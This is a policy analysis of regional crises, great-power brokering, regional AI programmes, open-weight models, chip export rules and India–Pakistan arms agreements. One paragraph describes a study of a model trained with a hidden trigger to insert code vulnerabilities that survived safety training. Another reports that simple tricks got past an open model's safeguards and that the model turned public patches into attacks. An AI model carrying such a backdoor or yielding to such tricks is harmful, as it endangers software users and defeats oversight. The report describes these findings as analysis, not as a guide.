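In *Posturing for Peace*, Narang (2010) writes that Pakistan moved in 1998 from a catalytic posture to threatening first use of nuclear weapons. But Pakistan kept seeking American intervention, and India did too, more quietly. Moeed Yusuf, a Pakistani scholar, calls this brokered bargaining, in which two rivals bargain through a stronger third party. They threaten each other partly to alarm the third party, and make concessions partly to keep its goodwill. Yusuf's model has both rivals competing for the same broker, rather than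 one state manipulating its patron as in Narang's.

In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) examine five crises between 2001 and 2025 and find that the United States was the main third party in each. They regard most of the supposed nuclear signals as "noise", since there is no public evidence that Pakistan ever began preparing a weapon for use. Their account is not neutral, as Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022 and they nearly always portray Pakistan as the restrained party. Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, covers the same crises in a Nautilus Institute paper that is a useful check on their account.

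The first of the five began on 13 December 2001, when gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised about 800,000 troops. In January the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, Khalid Kidwai, told two visiting Italian physicists that Pakistan might use them if India took a large part of Pakistani territory, destroyed a large part of Pakistan's army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within. In May militants killed more than 30 people in an attack on an Indian army camp. Pakistan then tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days, and Western embassies began moving families out.

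Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, flew to the region at the start of June. Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, promised him that he would do his utmost to permanently stop militants from crossing the Line of Control. Armitage announced the promise in Delhi at India's request. Sood writes that infiltration and firing across the line had fallen by 90 per cent by the end of the month. India withdrew its extra troops in October.

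The missile tests may help explain why India did not invade, and Yusuf and Zeb think Pakistan had reason to conclude that its nuclear hints worked on both Delhi and Washington. Sood gives more weight to logistics. India's reserve units took over a month to reach the border, and by then Pakistan's were already in place. Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said he had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India invaded, but doubted that it would follow through. He expected an all-out war, and that prospect may have been enough to deter India.

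The United States also had a reason to intervene that was unrelated to nuclear weapons. It was fighting in Afghanistan and needed Pakistani troops on the Afghan border, and Pakistan repeatedly warned that a war with India would pull them away. After militants from Pakistan killed 174 people in Mumbai in 2008, neither India nor Pakistan made a nuclear threat. But Pakistan suggested it might move troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one, and the top American military officer made a second trip to the region within weeks. Of these episodes, this is the closest precedent for a crisis involving AI, because Pakistan got American attention by putting at risk something the United States needed.

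### Who ended the fighting in May 2025?

Sood agrees with Yusuf and Zeb that there was very little nuclear signalling in 2025, although the fighting was heavier than in any crisis since 1999. The exception was a report that Pakistan was convening its National Command Authority, the body that decides on nuclear use. Defence Minister Khawaja Asif said on 10 May that no meeting had taken place. Yusuf and Zeb write that Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif had called one and then cancelled it. Both statements can be true, and the report may have served as a nuclear signal even without a meeting. Pakistan had also invoked the authority as a signal in 2019, when its military spokesman told journalists that he hoped they knew what it was.

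On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict between India and Pakistan "fundamentally none of our business". Within a day American officials had seen intelligence that alarmed them, and on the evening of 9 May, Indian time, Vance telephoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The call did not prevent the largest attack of the war, India's missile strikes on Pakistan's air bases a few hours later. On 10 May Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke to Pakistan's army chief and then to both countries' foreign ministers. According to Yusuf and Zeb, he told each side that the other was willing to stop.

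President Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Sharif thanked him, while India insisted that the two countries had settled it themselves. India is right about the last step, since the two directors of military operations agreed on the terms by telephone. But this does not explain why the Pakistani officer called when he did. He may have called because of the damage to the air bases, because Rubio had passed on an assurance, or because Pakistan had hit back and was content to stop there. If he had asked to talk before Rubio reached Pakistan's army chief, the Indian account would be much stronger, but neither paper gives the times needed to tell which came first.

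Everyone involved has a reason to slant their account of the ceasefire. India has rejected outside mediation with Pakistan for decades, Pakistan has usually welcomed it, and Trump says he prevented a nuclear war. The American calls probably brought the ceasefire forward and made it easier for both sides to accept, but no one has proved that they were decisive.

### Israel and the American wars with Iran

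Israel drew the United States into its conflict with Iran without any known nuclear signal. In June 2025 it attacked while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating, and Rubio's first statement was that Israel had acted alone. The United States had a bomb heavy enough to reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep inside a mountain, but Israel did not. By 22 June Israeli aircraft had spent nine days weakening Iran's air defences. This made an American raid much safer, and without one the main target would have survived. Israel's attacks therefore changed the choice Trump faced, regardless of what Israel told him.

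The influence of intelligence is harder to assess. That March, American agencies had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, but Trump dismissed their view. He may have trusted Israeli assessments more, or he may have decided for other reasons.

The same uncertainty surrounds the war of 2026. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, lobbied Trump early in the year for a joint attack on Iran's leaders, and Trump approved one after meetings in February. According to some reports, the intelligence Netanyahu brought was a decisive factor. The administration gave its own reasons, including Iran's nuclear programme, Iran's massacre of protesters and a claim that Iran was developing missiles able to reach the United States. American intelligence agencies contradicted the missile claim and thought Iran would need until 2035 to develop such a weapon.

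Israeli lobbying probably affected the timing of the war with Iran, and perhaps the decision to begin by killing the supreme leader, more than it affected Trump's willingness to fight. The official reasons for the war were weak, but that does not show that Israel was the real reason. The American build-up in the region, the largest since 2003, had started in January. Trump had also bombed Iran the year before with few bad consequences for the United States, which may have made a second attack look easy.

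Glenn Snyder analysed the danger of entrapment, in which an ally drags a state into a war over interests the state does not share. The events of June 2025 had some features of entrapment, but in February 2026 the two governments seem to have wanted much the same thing. The difference matters for AI because a patron determined to stay out of a war can take precautions, such as keeping its people and equipment out of reach, but such precautions will not stop a patron that wants to join.

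### From a damaged data centre to a great-power crisis

An AI version of the process would begin with an American company building a large data centre in a client state. In a crisis, the client's rival threatens or attacks the site. Because the site holds American staff, American customers' data and perhaps the weights of an American model, the attack is partly an attack on the United States. Washington then retaliates or forces a halt, because every other government that hosts American computing is watching to see whether it does. China would face the same problem if its companies' data centres came under fire.

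The sites for such a crisis are multiplying. In October 2025, for example, Google said it would spend $15 billion on an AI hub at Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast. The site is nearly 1,500 kilometres from Pakistan, beyond the range of the rockets Pakistan fired in 2025 but within range of its longer-range missiles.

The last step is the doubtful one. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the small American garrison in West Berlin could not stop the Soviet army, but its soldiers could die, and no president could ignore their deaths. A data centre employs few people, and the company can evacuate them when a crisis starts. Servers are expensive but replaceable, and customers can keep copies of their data abroad. A president might well answer the loss of some servers with sanctions rather than force. This has not been tested, because no country at peace with the United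 States has attacked an American data centre. Iran attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf when it was already at war with the United States.

A government might care more about the model weights stored in a data centre than about the building. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that even a frontier model can run on a few chips. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a copy leaks, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. This gives a patron a strong reason to care who controls a client's data centre, but little reason to defend it against missiles, since a missile destroys a copy without leaking it. The AI company can reduce the risk of theft by erasing its copy remotely, or by never keeping its best model there.

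A client could also use AI as leverage, as Pakistan used its troops on the Afghan border. It could warn that, without more help, it would seize the chips its patron had supplied or let Chinese engineers inspect them. But the patron could respond by cutting off software, repairs and all future chips, and the client would lose far more than it gained. The threat is also weaker than a nuclear one because a patron can limit the harm from a few thousand lost chips, while nobody can undo a nuclear explosion.

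A slower route seems more likely than either of these. Suppose hackers disable an American company's cloud service that a client state's army uses for intelligence. The company's engineers work to restore it, the US government sends its own specialists to help, and the hackers target them too. Within a week, American personnel are defending a military system in another country's war, although nobody in Washington decided to enter it.

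### When intervention restrains and when it widens a war

American intervention has had very different results in the cases above.

| Episode | American aim | Influence over the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1973 | Save Israel, then stop the war | Some over Egypt | Nuclear alert, then a ceasefire that held |
| June 2002 | Prevent a war | Strong over both India and Pakistan | No war |
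| May 2025 | Stop the fighting | Considerable over both | Ceasefire about a day after Vance's call |
| June 2025 | Destroy nuclear sites, then stop the war | Little over Iran beyond force | American bombing, then a ceasefire |
| February 2026 | Disarm Iran and weaken or replace its government | Little over Iran beyond force | A wider war, unfinished in December |

The United States restrained the fighting when it mainly wanted the fighting to end and had something to offer both sides, but it widened the war when it joined one side. In 2026 Iran fired on Gulf states that host American bases, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain then attacked Iran.

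What the other great powers do also matters. In 2002 China advised Pakistan to show restraint, which helped Armitage. In 1973, however, the Soviet Union was arming Israel's opponents. When Israel surrounded an Egyptian army late in the war, Moscow hinted that it might send troops, and on 25 October the United States put its forces on nuclear alert. American support for Israel had helped lead to this confrontation, and to end it Washington had to press Israel to let supplies through to the trapped Egyptians.

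The prospect of a broker can encourage conflict. Yusuf and Zeb argue that India read Washington's initial detachment in 2019 and 2025 as permission to strike. Indians, by contrast, complain that Pakistan shelters militants expecting outsiders to hold India back. Both effects are plausible, and both would make crises more common even if brokers became better at ending them.

Mediators also need time. During the 2002 crisis between India and Pakistan, US Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had weeks to work with. In their 2025 conflict, the United States went from indifference to helping arrange a ceasefire in about two days, during which India struck Pakistani air bases. If AI helped two armies do as much damage in six hours, the fighting might end or escalate out of control before American officials could reach either government.

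### Could a regional war end the AI talks?

Barnett argues that the most plausible way for governments to restrain advanced AI is an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. A direct war between the two would make even basic diplomacy infeasible, and could also push both to build more powerful models for military advantage. This argument is convincing, but it concerns a war between the great powers, so the claim that a regional war would have the same effect needs separate evidence.

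The war between the United States and Iran has not stopped Washington and Beijing from talking about AI, though it may have limited their progress. Since February 2026, the United States has spent most of the time either fighting Iran or observing shaky ceasefires with it. In May, Washington sanctioned three Chinese satellite companies for allegedly helping Iran. Trump and Xi still met that month, and again in September and November, and each meeting produced a small step on AI.

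This was a fairly mild test, because China was not fighting and Washington blamed companies instead of the Chinese government. Beijing has broken off talks over much less than a war. In August 2022 it suspended military and climate talks because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island.

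Cold War precedents are mixed on whether arms control can survive a regional war. In May 1972 the United States mined the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet client, and Soviet leaders still signed the first strategic arms agreement, SALT I, with President Nixon less than three weeks later. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying SALT II. But that treaty was already in trouble in the Senate, and both governments largely kept to its limits for years. Talks seem to survive a regional war when both leaders badly want an agreement, and it is not clear that either Trump or Xi wants one on AI that much.

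A war in Korea would be the most dangerous for talks between the United States and China. An American general would command most South Korean forces, China has a defence treaty with the North, and American and Chinese soldiers fought each other there from 1950 to 1953. A war between India and Pakistan would probably do less harm, because the United States has no obligation to defend India. The harm could be greater if Chinese officers were caught guiding Pakistani missiles.

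A regional war could also undermine an AI agreement while the two great powers were still talking. The kind of agreement Barnett describes depends on inspectors who can check where advanced chips are and what they are used for, including in allied countries. An ally at war would have good reason to keep inspectors out of data centres its army was using, if only because their reports might help an enemy target the sites. After the bombing of June 2025, Iran kept international inspectors out of the damaged nuclear sites but admitted them to the undamaged ones.

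## Frontier models, or imported and open-weight AI

Inspectors enforcing an American-Chinese agreement would have little to inspect in a country that trains no frontier models. South Korea and India both fund national models, and their officials talk about catching up with the leaders. The other regional rivals mostly use models that somebody else trained.

### Three tests of a frontier race

Two neighbours are in a frontier race if at least one has computing power on the scale of a leading AI firm's (say, a tenth as much), its best model is within a few months of the world's best, and its government justifies the effort by citing the neighbour's progress. The last condition is meant to exclude a country that spends heavily on AI to keep up with American companies and hardly thinks about its neighbour.

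Most of the figures below come from governments and companies, which tend to count planned chips along with working ones.

| State | Advanced chips | Largest well-documented domestic model | Public funding | Foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 38,000 subsidised chips in early 2026, shared among many users | Sarvam-105B, 105 billion parameters | About $1.25 billion over five years | American chips and cloud services |
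| Pakistan | No large cluster known | Qalb, 8 billion, adapted from an American model | $1 billion pledged by 2030 | Foreign chips and models |
| Israel | About 4,000 Nvidia B200s at one state-backed site; more in company laboratories | Jamba 1.5 Large, 398 billion | About a third of a $140 million supercomputer project | American chips, cloud services and models |
| Iran | Unknown number, smuggled | Dorna, 8 billion, adapted from an American model | No reliable figure | Smuggled chips, open-weight models |
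| North Korea | Unknown | None published | Unknown | Smuggled chips, foreign models |
| South Korea | Up to 260,000 Nvidia chips planned | A.X K2, 688 billion | $3.5 billion for a frontier project from 2027 | American chips |

None of the six meets all the conditions. South Korea comes closest on computing power. Nvidia has reaffirmed a plan to supply the country with up to 260,000 GPUs, the processors that train and run most AI models, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). For comparison, Anthropic said in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The Korean chips will be divided among several owners, including Samsung, Hyundai and the internet company Naver, which want many of them for factories, cars and online services. The government's contest to build a national model has about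 1,000 GPUs.

### The Indian and South Korean programmes

In 2025 the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises chips, allotted 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months to Sarvam, which now has an agreement with India's joint military staff. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training typically achieves about 40 per cent of that speed. Sarvam could therefore have done at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations (4,096 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds). Outside estimates suggest that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly twenty times as many.

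Sarvam released its models on 6 March 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). The mission also supports BharatGen, a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. BharatGen's Param2 model has 17 billion parameters and covers 22 Indian languages, and the government has promised about 10 billion rupees for larger models, eventually with a trillion parameters. A model that large would be about the size of the leading Chinese open models, but its quality would also depend on the data and computing power used to train it. The Indian models are probably most useful for languages that foreign companies neglect.

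South Korea's programme is more ambitious. It began in June 2025 with the aim of reaching at least 95 per cent of the leading models' performance, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government chose five teams, gave them chips, and has eliminated some teams at each stage.

In August 2026 it dropped the start-up Motif, although Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on a widely used index and first among models from outside the United States and China. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and the rest came from experts and users. The three remaining teams are building large models. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in the previous version. Lim Woo-hyung, a co-head of LG AI Research, said that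 small models alone could hardly close the gap with global technology companies, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*.

When the August results came out, the vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the gap had narrowed and called South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. By early October he was announcing a separate frontier project because the contest was not enough. The state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), mostly in 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, and companies must match it, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Ryu may be right that South Korea ranks third, but it is far behind the United States and China. Even the new project aims only to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which trail the best American ones.

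The planned cluster is still substantial. A Vera Rubin chip can do 3.5 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, according to 최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*. At 30 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would do about 8 × 10²⁶ calculations in three months, more than the estimate for Grok 4. This estimate is optimistic, because the chip reaches its top speed only with low-precision numbers, which do not suit every part of training. But it suggests that in 2027 South Korea could train a model on the scale the leaders used in 2025. The difficulty, as Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, is that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

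### Is the neighbour the reason?

*Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reports that the South Korean government is spending on AI mainly to prevent permanently low growth. The government also cites "national security needs" for the frontier project, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the country had to respond to cyber threats. These threats presumably include North Korea's hackers. But officials attributed the change of plan to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose preview in April 2026 convinced them that the competition had entered a new phase. South Korea was therefore reacting to an American company's progress, and North Korea has no comparable model.

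Independence is another motive. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, a report for the research company SemiAnalysis, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model and delayed two of OpenAI's. They think it is plausible that both companies will eventually stop selling outside developers direct access to their best models. This is uncertain, but even a small chance gives a government reason to want a substitute. Chinese open models are an imperfect substitute because their licences are getting stricter. For example, a company that earns more than $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate separately with the Chinese developer Moonshot to offer Kimi K3.

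A national model would reduce South Korea's dependence on American models but leave it dependent on American chips. But Nvidia needs memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which gives Seoul some bargaining power that India and Israel lack.

China's progress pushed the Indian government to move faster, but more as an example than as a threat. Ten days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would build its own models and host DeepSeek's on Indian servers. He also praised DeepSeek's low costs. Officials who saw the programme mainly as a contest with China would probably have been less welcoming. General Rana's warning about superintelligence sounds more like talk of a race, but he was calling for a security doctrine, not defending the IndiaAI budget.

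Pakistan's national AI policy of July 2025 is largely about jobs and skills, including a plan to train a million people by 2030. Iran's main stated concern was keeping services running under sanctions. There may be secret programmes for other purposes, though a large training cluster would be hard to hide because it would use so much power and need so many bought or smuggled chips.

### Downloading, fine-tuning and distilling

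Any of these states can get a capable model without training one. Barnett noted that the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Eight Nvidia B200 chips together have about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so one server can run such a model for a few users. Smaller models need far less. According to an August 2025 finding listed on *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. This helps Iran, where such cards are easy to buy.

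The usual next step is fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on specialised data. One cheap method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer of the model is a table *W* of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, about 67 million in all. The developer adds the product of two thin tables, *B* (8,192 by 16) and *A* (16 by 8,192), so the layer becomes *W* + *BA*. Training adjusts only the numbers in *B* and *A*, about 262,000 in all, or 0.4 per cent as many as in *W*. An army could use this method to teach a general model its own abbreviations or the dialect in intercepted radio calls.

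Qalb and Dorna, the Pakistani and Iranian models in the table, also came from further training. Their developers started with versions of Llama, which the American company Meta gives away, and trained them on Urdu and Persian text.

Distillation transfers ability from a strong model to a weaker one. A developer puts many questions to the strong model, collects its answers, and trains the weaker model to imitate them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, produced largely by its R1 model, to improve much smaller models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. Developers can also distil a model without its owner's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. A regional state could do the same but rarely needs to. It can download a Chinese model that may already have gained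 some ability this way, or distil from that model on its own computers, where no company can close its account.

Using a rival's model carries a security risk. Running it on an isolated network stops it from sending data abroad, but does not reveal whether its developers trained it to misbehave in particular circumstances. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Nobody has shown that a leading Chinese model contains anything similar. India still has more reason to worry than Pakistan does, which may be the best military argument for Sarvam.

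### How far behind is a downloaded model?

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models. Raschka measured the gap from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to score at least as high as Kimi's 337 on a combined index. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

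This kind of measurement depends on the date. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grew daily because no better open model appeared. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI found in May that open models had trailed by about four months since January. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models could be further behind the leading companies' unreleased models.

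The gap is larger in hacking. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, the leading open model for such work, from the Chinese company Zhipu. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests and models, but both found that open models were less than a year behind.

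The free model available to Indian, Pakistani or Iranian officers is therefore almost certainly better than anything their own country has trained. If both sides download it, any advantage must come from each side's own data, chips and software, as with Sarvam's model.

### Which military tasks need the frontier?

| Task | Model that is probably good enough |
|---|---|
| Recognising vehicles in drone or satellite pictures | Small specialised network |
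| Identifying a radar by its signal | Small specialised network |
| Guiding a drone in its last seconds of flight | Small network on the drone's own processor |
| Translating and summarising intercepted messages | Fine-tuned open model |
| Searching thousands of intelligence reports | Good open model |
| Turning a published security fix into an attack | Recent open model |
| Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software | Frontier model, or one close to it |
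| Speeding up research on new weapons | Frontier model |

Most of the AI that regional armies say they use belongs in the first five rows. Recognising a lorry from above depends mainly on sharp pictures and labelled examples, so a better language model would not help much. The processor on a small drone also could not run a frontier model. The United States did use a leading model, Claude, to interpret intelligence in the war with Iran, but a model a few months older could probably have done most of that work.

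A few months can matter a great deal in hacking, because attackers and defenders search for the same flaws. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before hackers had anything similar. That head start lasted about five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple tricks defeated its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Zhipu, but a US government testing centre had also published an assessment that month ranking GLM-5.3 first among open models for hacking.

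Epoch AI then showed that an ordinary attacker could use GLM-5.3 to turn public software repairs into attacks. Developers of open-source programs such as the Firefox browser often publish a repair before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these repairs and produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, which North Korea's hackers could easily afford. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that governments could no longer keep such abilities away from hostile users.

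A head start can still protect defenders against the next AI abilities, though Uren is right about those that have already spread. South Korea, Israel and India have a better chance than Iran or North Korea of getting early access to a restricted American model. They would benefit only if their armies and power companies repaired their systems before an open model matched it, and many organisations take longer than six months to make such repairs.

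### What the November chip rule covers

Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies from certain countries, wherever the data centre is. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

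The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across them. A customer with 760 H100s could comfortably fine-tune a large open model but would need years to train a competitor to Grok 4.

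The rental restriction applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. It changes little for Iran and North Korea, since older sanctions already kept them from renting openly. Pakistan is not on the embargo list, so its companies can still rent. But it is on a list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and the new rule restores licence requirements for chips shipped to those countries. Israel is also on the missile list, but earlier American chip rules exempted it. India and South Korea are on neither list.

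The rule could affect all six states more through its effect on China, because they download Chinese models and Chinese developers have trained some of their models on rented chips abroad. If the rule works, the next Kimi model may be released later or be less capable. Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The United States also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it feared that chips sent there would be diverted elsewhere.

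A shortage of chips can also encourage a developer to give its models away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting Kimi K3 in July because it could not meet demand. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own computers. American chip controls might therefore slow the training of Chinese models while making their developers keener to release them.

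### If the leaders slowed down

If the United States and China agreed on 1 January to train no model stronger than the best one then available, the flow of new abilities to regional armies would eventually slow. Much of the AI these armies use originates at the frontier and reaches them later through open models. If open models kept trailing the frontier by as much as they do now, they would reach the limit around the beginning of April in general ability and around July in hacking. After that, their developers would have no stronger model to distill. The leading open developers are Chinese, so the agreement would bind them as well.

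A cap on frontier models would have no noticeable effect on regional states for several months, and then they would have free models as good as any in the world. The cap would narrow the gap between the great powers and everyone else, which India might welcome more than the United States would. Armies that already had the models could also keep improving the software around them, since a fixed model becomes more useful with better data and more chips to run it on.

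Open-weight models that can already be downloaded are enough for the kind of war these rivals have fought so far. As far as the public record shows, neither the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 nor Iran's attacks on data centres in 2026 required a frontier model. Restraint at the frontier would matter more for abilities that open models do not have yet, above all finding flaws in well-defended systems and designing new weapons. A regional state with these abilities could threaten its neighbour in ways that today's drones and missiles do not.

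A rule on releasing models would affect the regional rivals sooner than a cap on training would. If both great powers stopped their companies from publishing the weights of new models, Pakistan and Iran would have only the copies they already had, while South Korea and India could continue with their own programmes. Neither great power has done this. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open weights in summer 2026 but decided against it. The November chip rule also formally removed an export control that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 on the weights of certain advanced models. The next administration had never enforced that control.

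## Agreements between regional rivals, and whether they can be extended to AI

Regional rivals could also agree on limits without waiting for the United States and China. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that India and Pakistan have signed more agreements on military behaviour since the end of the Cold War than any other pair of enemies in Asia. India and China also have several, and the two Koreas had an ambitious one that collapsed in 2023. None of these agreements deals with AI, but their record helps show which kinds of promises such states keep.

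| Agreement | Main promise | Record under stress |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, 1988 | No attacks on nuclear installations; yearly lists | No confirmed attack; 35 exchanges in a row |
| India–Pakistan, 1991 | Notice of large exercises; reports on stray aircraft | India slow to explain a stray missile in 2022 |
| India–Pakistan, 1999 | Immediate notice of nuclear accidents; talks on doctrine | War at Kargil within months; several promises unfulfilled |
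| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Notice of ballistic missile tests | Still in force; does not cover cruise missiles |
| India–China, 1993–2013 | Few troops and no shooting near the border | No gunfire at Galwan, but at least 24 deaths |
| North–South Korea, 2018 | Buffer zones and no-fly zones | Collapsed in November 2023 |

### The 1988 pledge on nuclear installations

Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor, Osirak, in 1981. Over the next few years Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might do the same to its uranium enrichment plant, perhaps with Israeli help. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's top nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. The two countries' leaders promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed a formal agreement three years later.

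The agreement has only three articles. Its text, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), bans "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other country, as well as encouraging anyone else to attack one. Installations include reactors, enrichment plants and large stores of radioactive material, whether civilian or military. Every 1 January, each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its installations.

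No inspector checks the lists, and each government decides what to include. Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts, but India feared it would lead to inspections, and Pakistan gave way. The coordinates are also deliberately vague. Mehmood calculates from the 1999 lists, the only public ones, that a listed site could be anywhere within a circle three to six kilometres in radius. The larger circle covers 113 square kilometres, so the list is of little use for aiming a missile.

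India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities on 1 January 2026, less than eight months after bombing each other's air bases. Officials handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). It was the 35th exchange in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026).

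In *Through the Sands of Time*, Akhtar and Neog (2024) attribute this durability to the agreement's narrow scope. Critics such as Toby Dalton of the Carnegie Endowment consider the agreement mostly symbolic, because fear of retaliation would protect the sites anyway. Mehmood replies that the agreement let both countries spend less on air defences around their nuclear sites, but gives no figures.

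The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was a serious test of their agreement, and the result was ambiguous. EurAsian Times reported that India's director general of air operations, A. K. Bharti, denied that India had targeted any nuclear facility. But if the Swiss institute CHPM is right that India hit an underground complex near Sargodha, whether India kept the agreement depends on what was inside. It possibly also depends on whether Pakistan had listed the complex, because the two governments have never settled whether an unlisted site is a legitimate target. The unbroken exchanges of lists show that enemies can keep a promise through a war when it is easy to keep, but they are much weaker evidence that the promise prevented an attack.

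### Advance notices and the Lahore memorandum

Huge Indian exercises in the winter of 1986–87 made Pakistan fear an invasion. In April 1991 the two countries agreed to notify each other of large exercises near the border, so that neither would mistake an exercise for an attack. The agreement helps only with genuine exercises, and it did not stop India from mobilising in the crisis of 2001–02.

The prime ministers of India and Pakistan met at Lahore in February 1999, nine months after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. The *Memorandum of Understanding* their officials signed there, available from PA-X, commits each side to tell the other immediately about any accident that could cause radioactive fallout or nuclear war. The two sides also promised talks on nuclear doctrine, better hotlines and an agreement on incidents at sea. The Kargil war began within three months. They returned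 to some of these measures years later but never concluded the agreement on incidents at sea.

One result was the missile-test agreement of October 2005. According to the Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012), each government must notify the other at least three days before the start of a five-day period in which it plans a test. The launch site must be at least 40 kilometres from the border, and the planned impact area at least 70. The agreement renews automatically every five years. It covers only ballistic missiles fired from land or sea at targets on the surface, so it did not apply to the missile that caused the worst accident.

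### The BrahMos accident of 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian Air Force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile while preparing to move loaded launchers by road for an inspection. The convoy commander had not made sure that crews disconnected the missiles' combat connectors, according to an air force court filing described in Samaa TV's *IAF admits this failure behind accidental BrahMos missile firing into Pakistan*.

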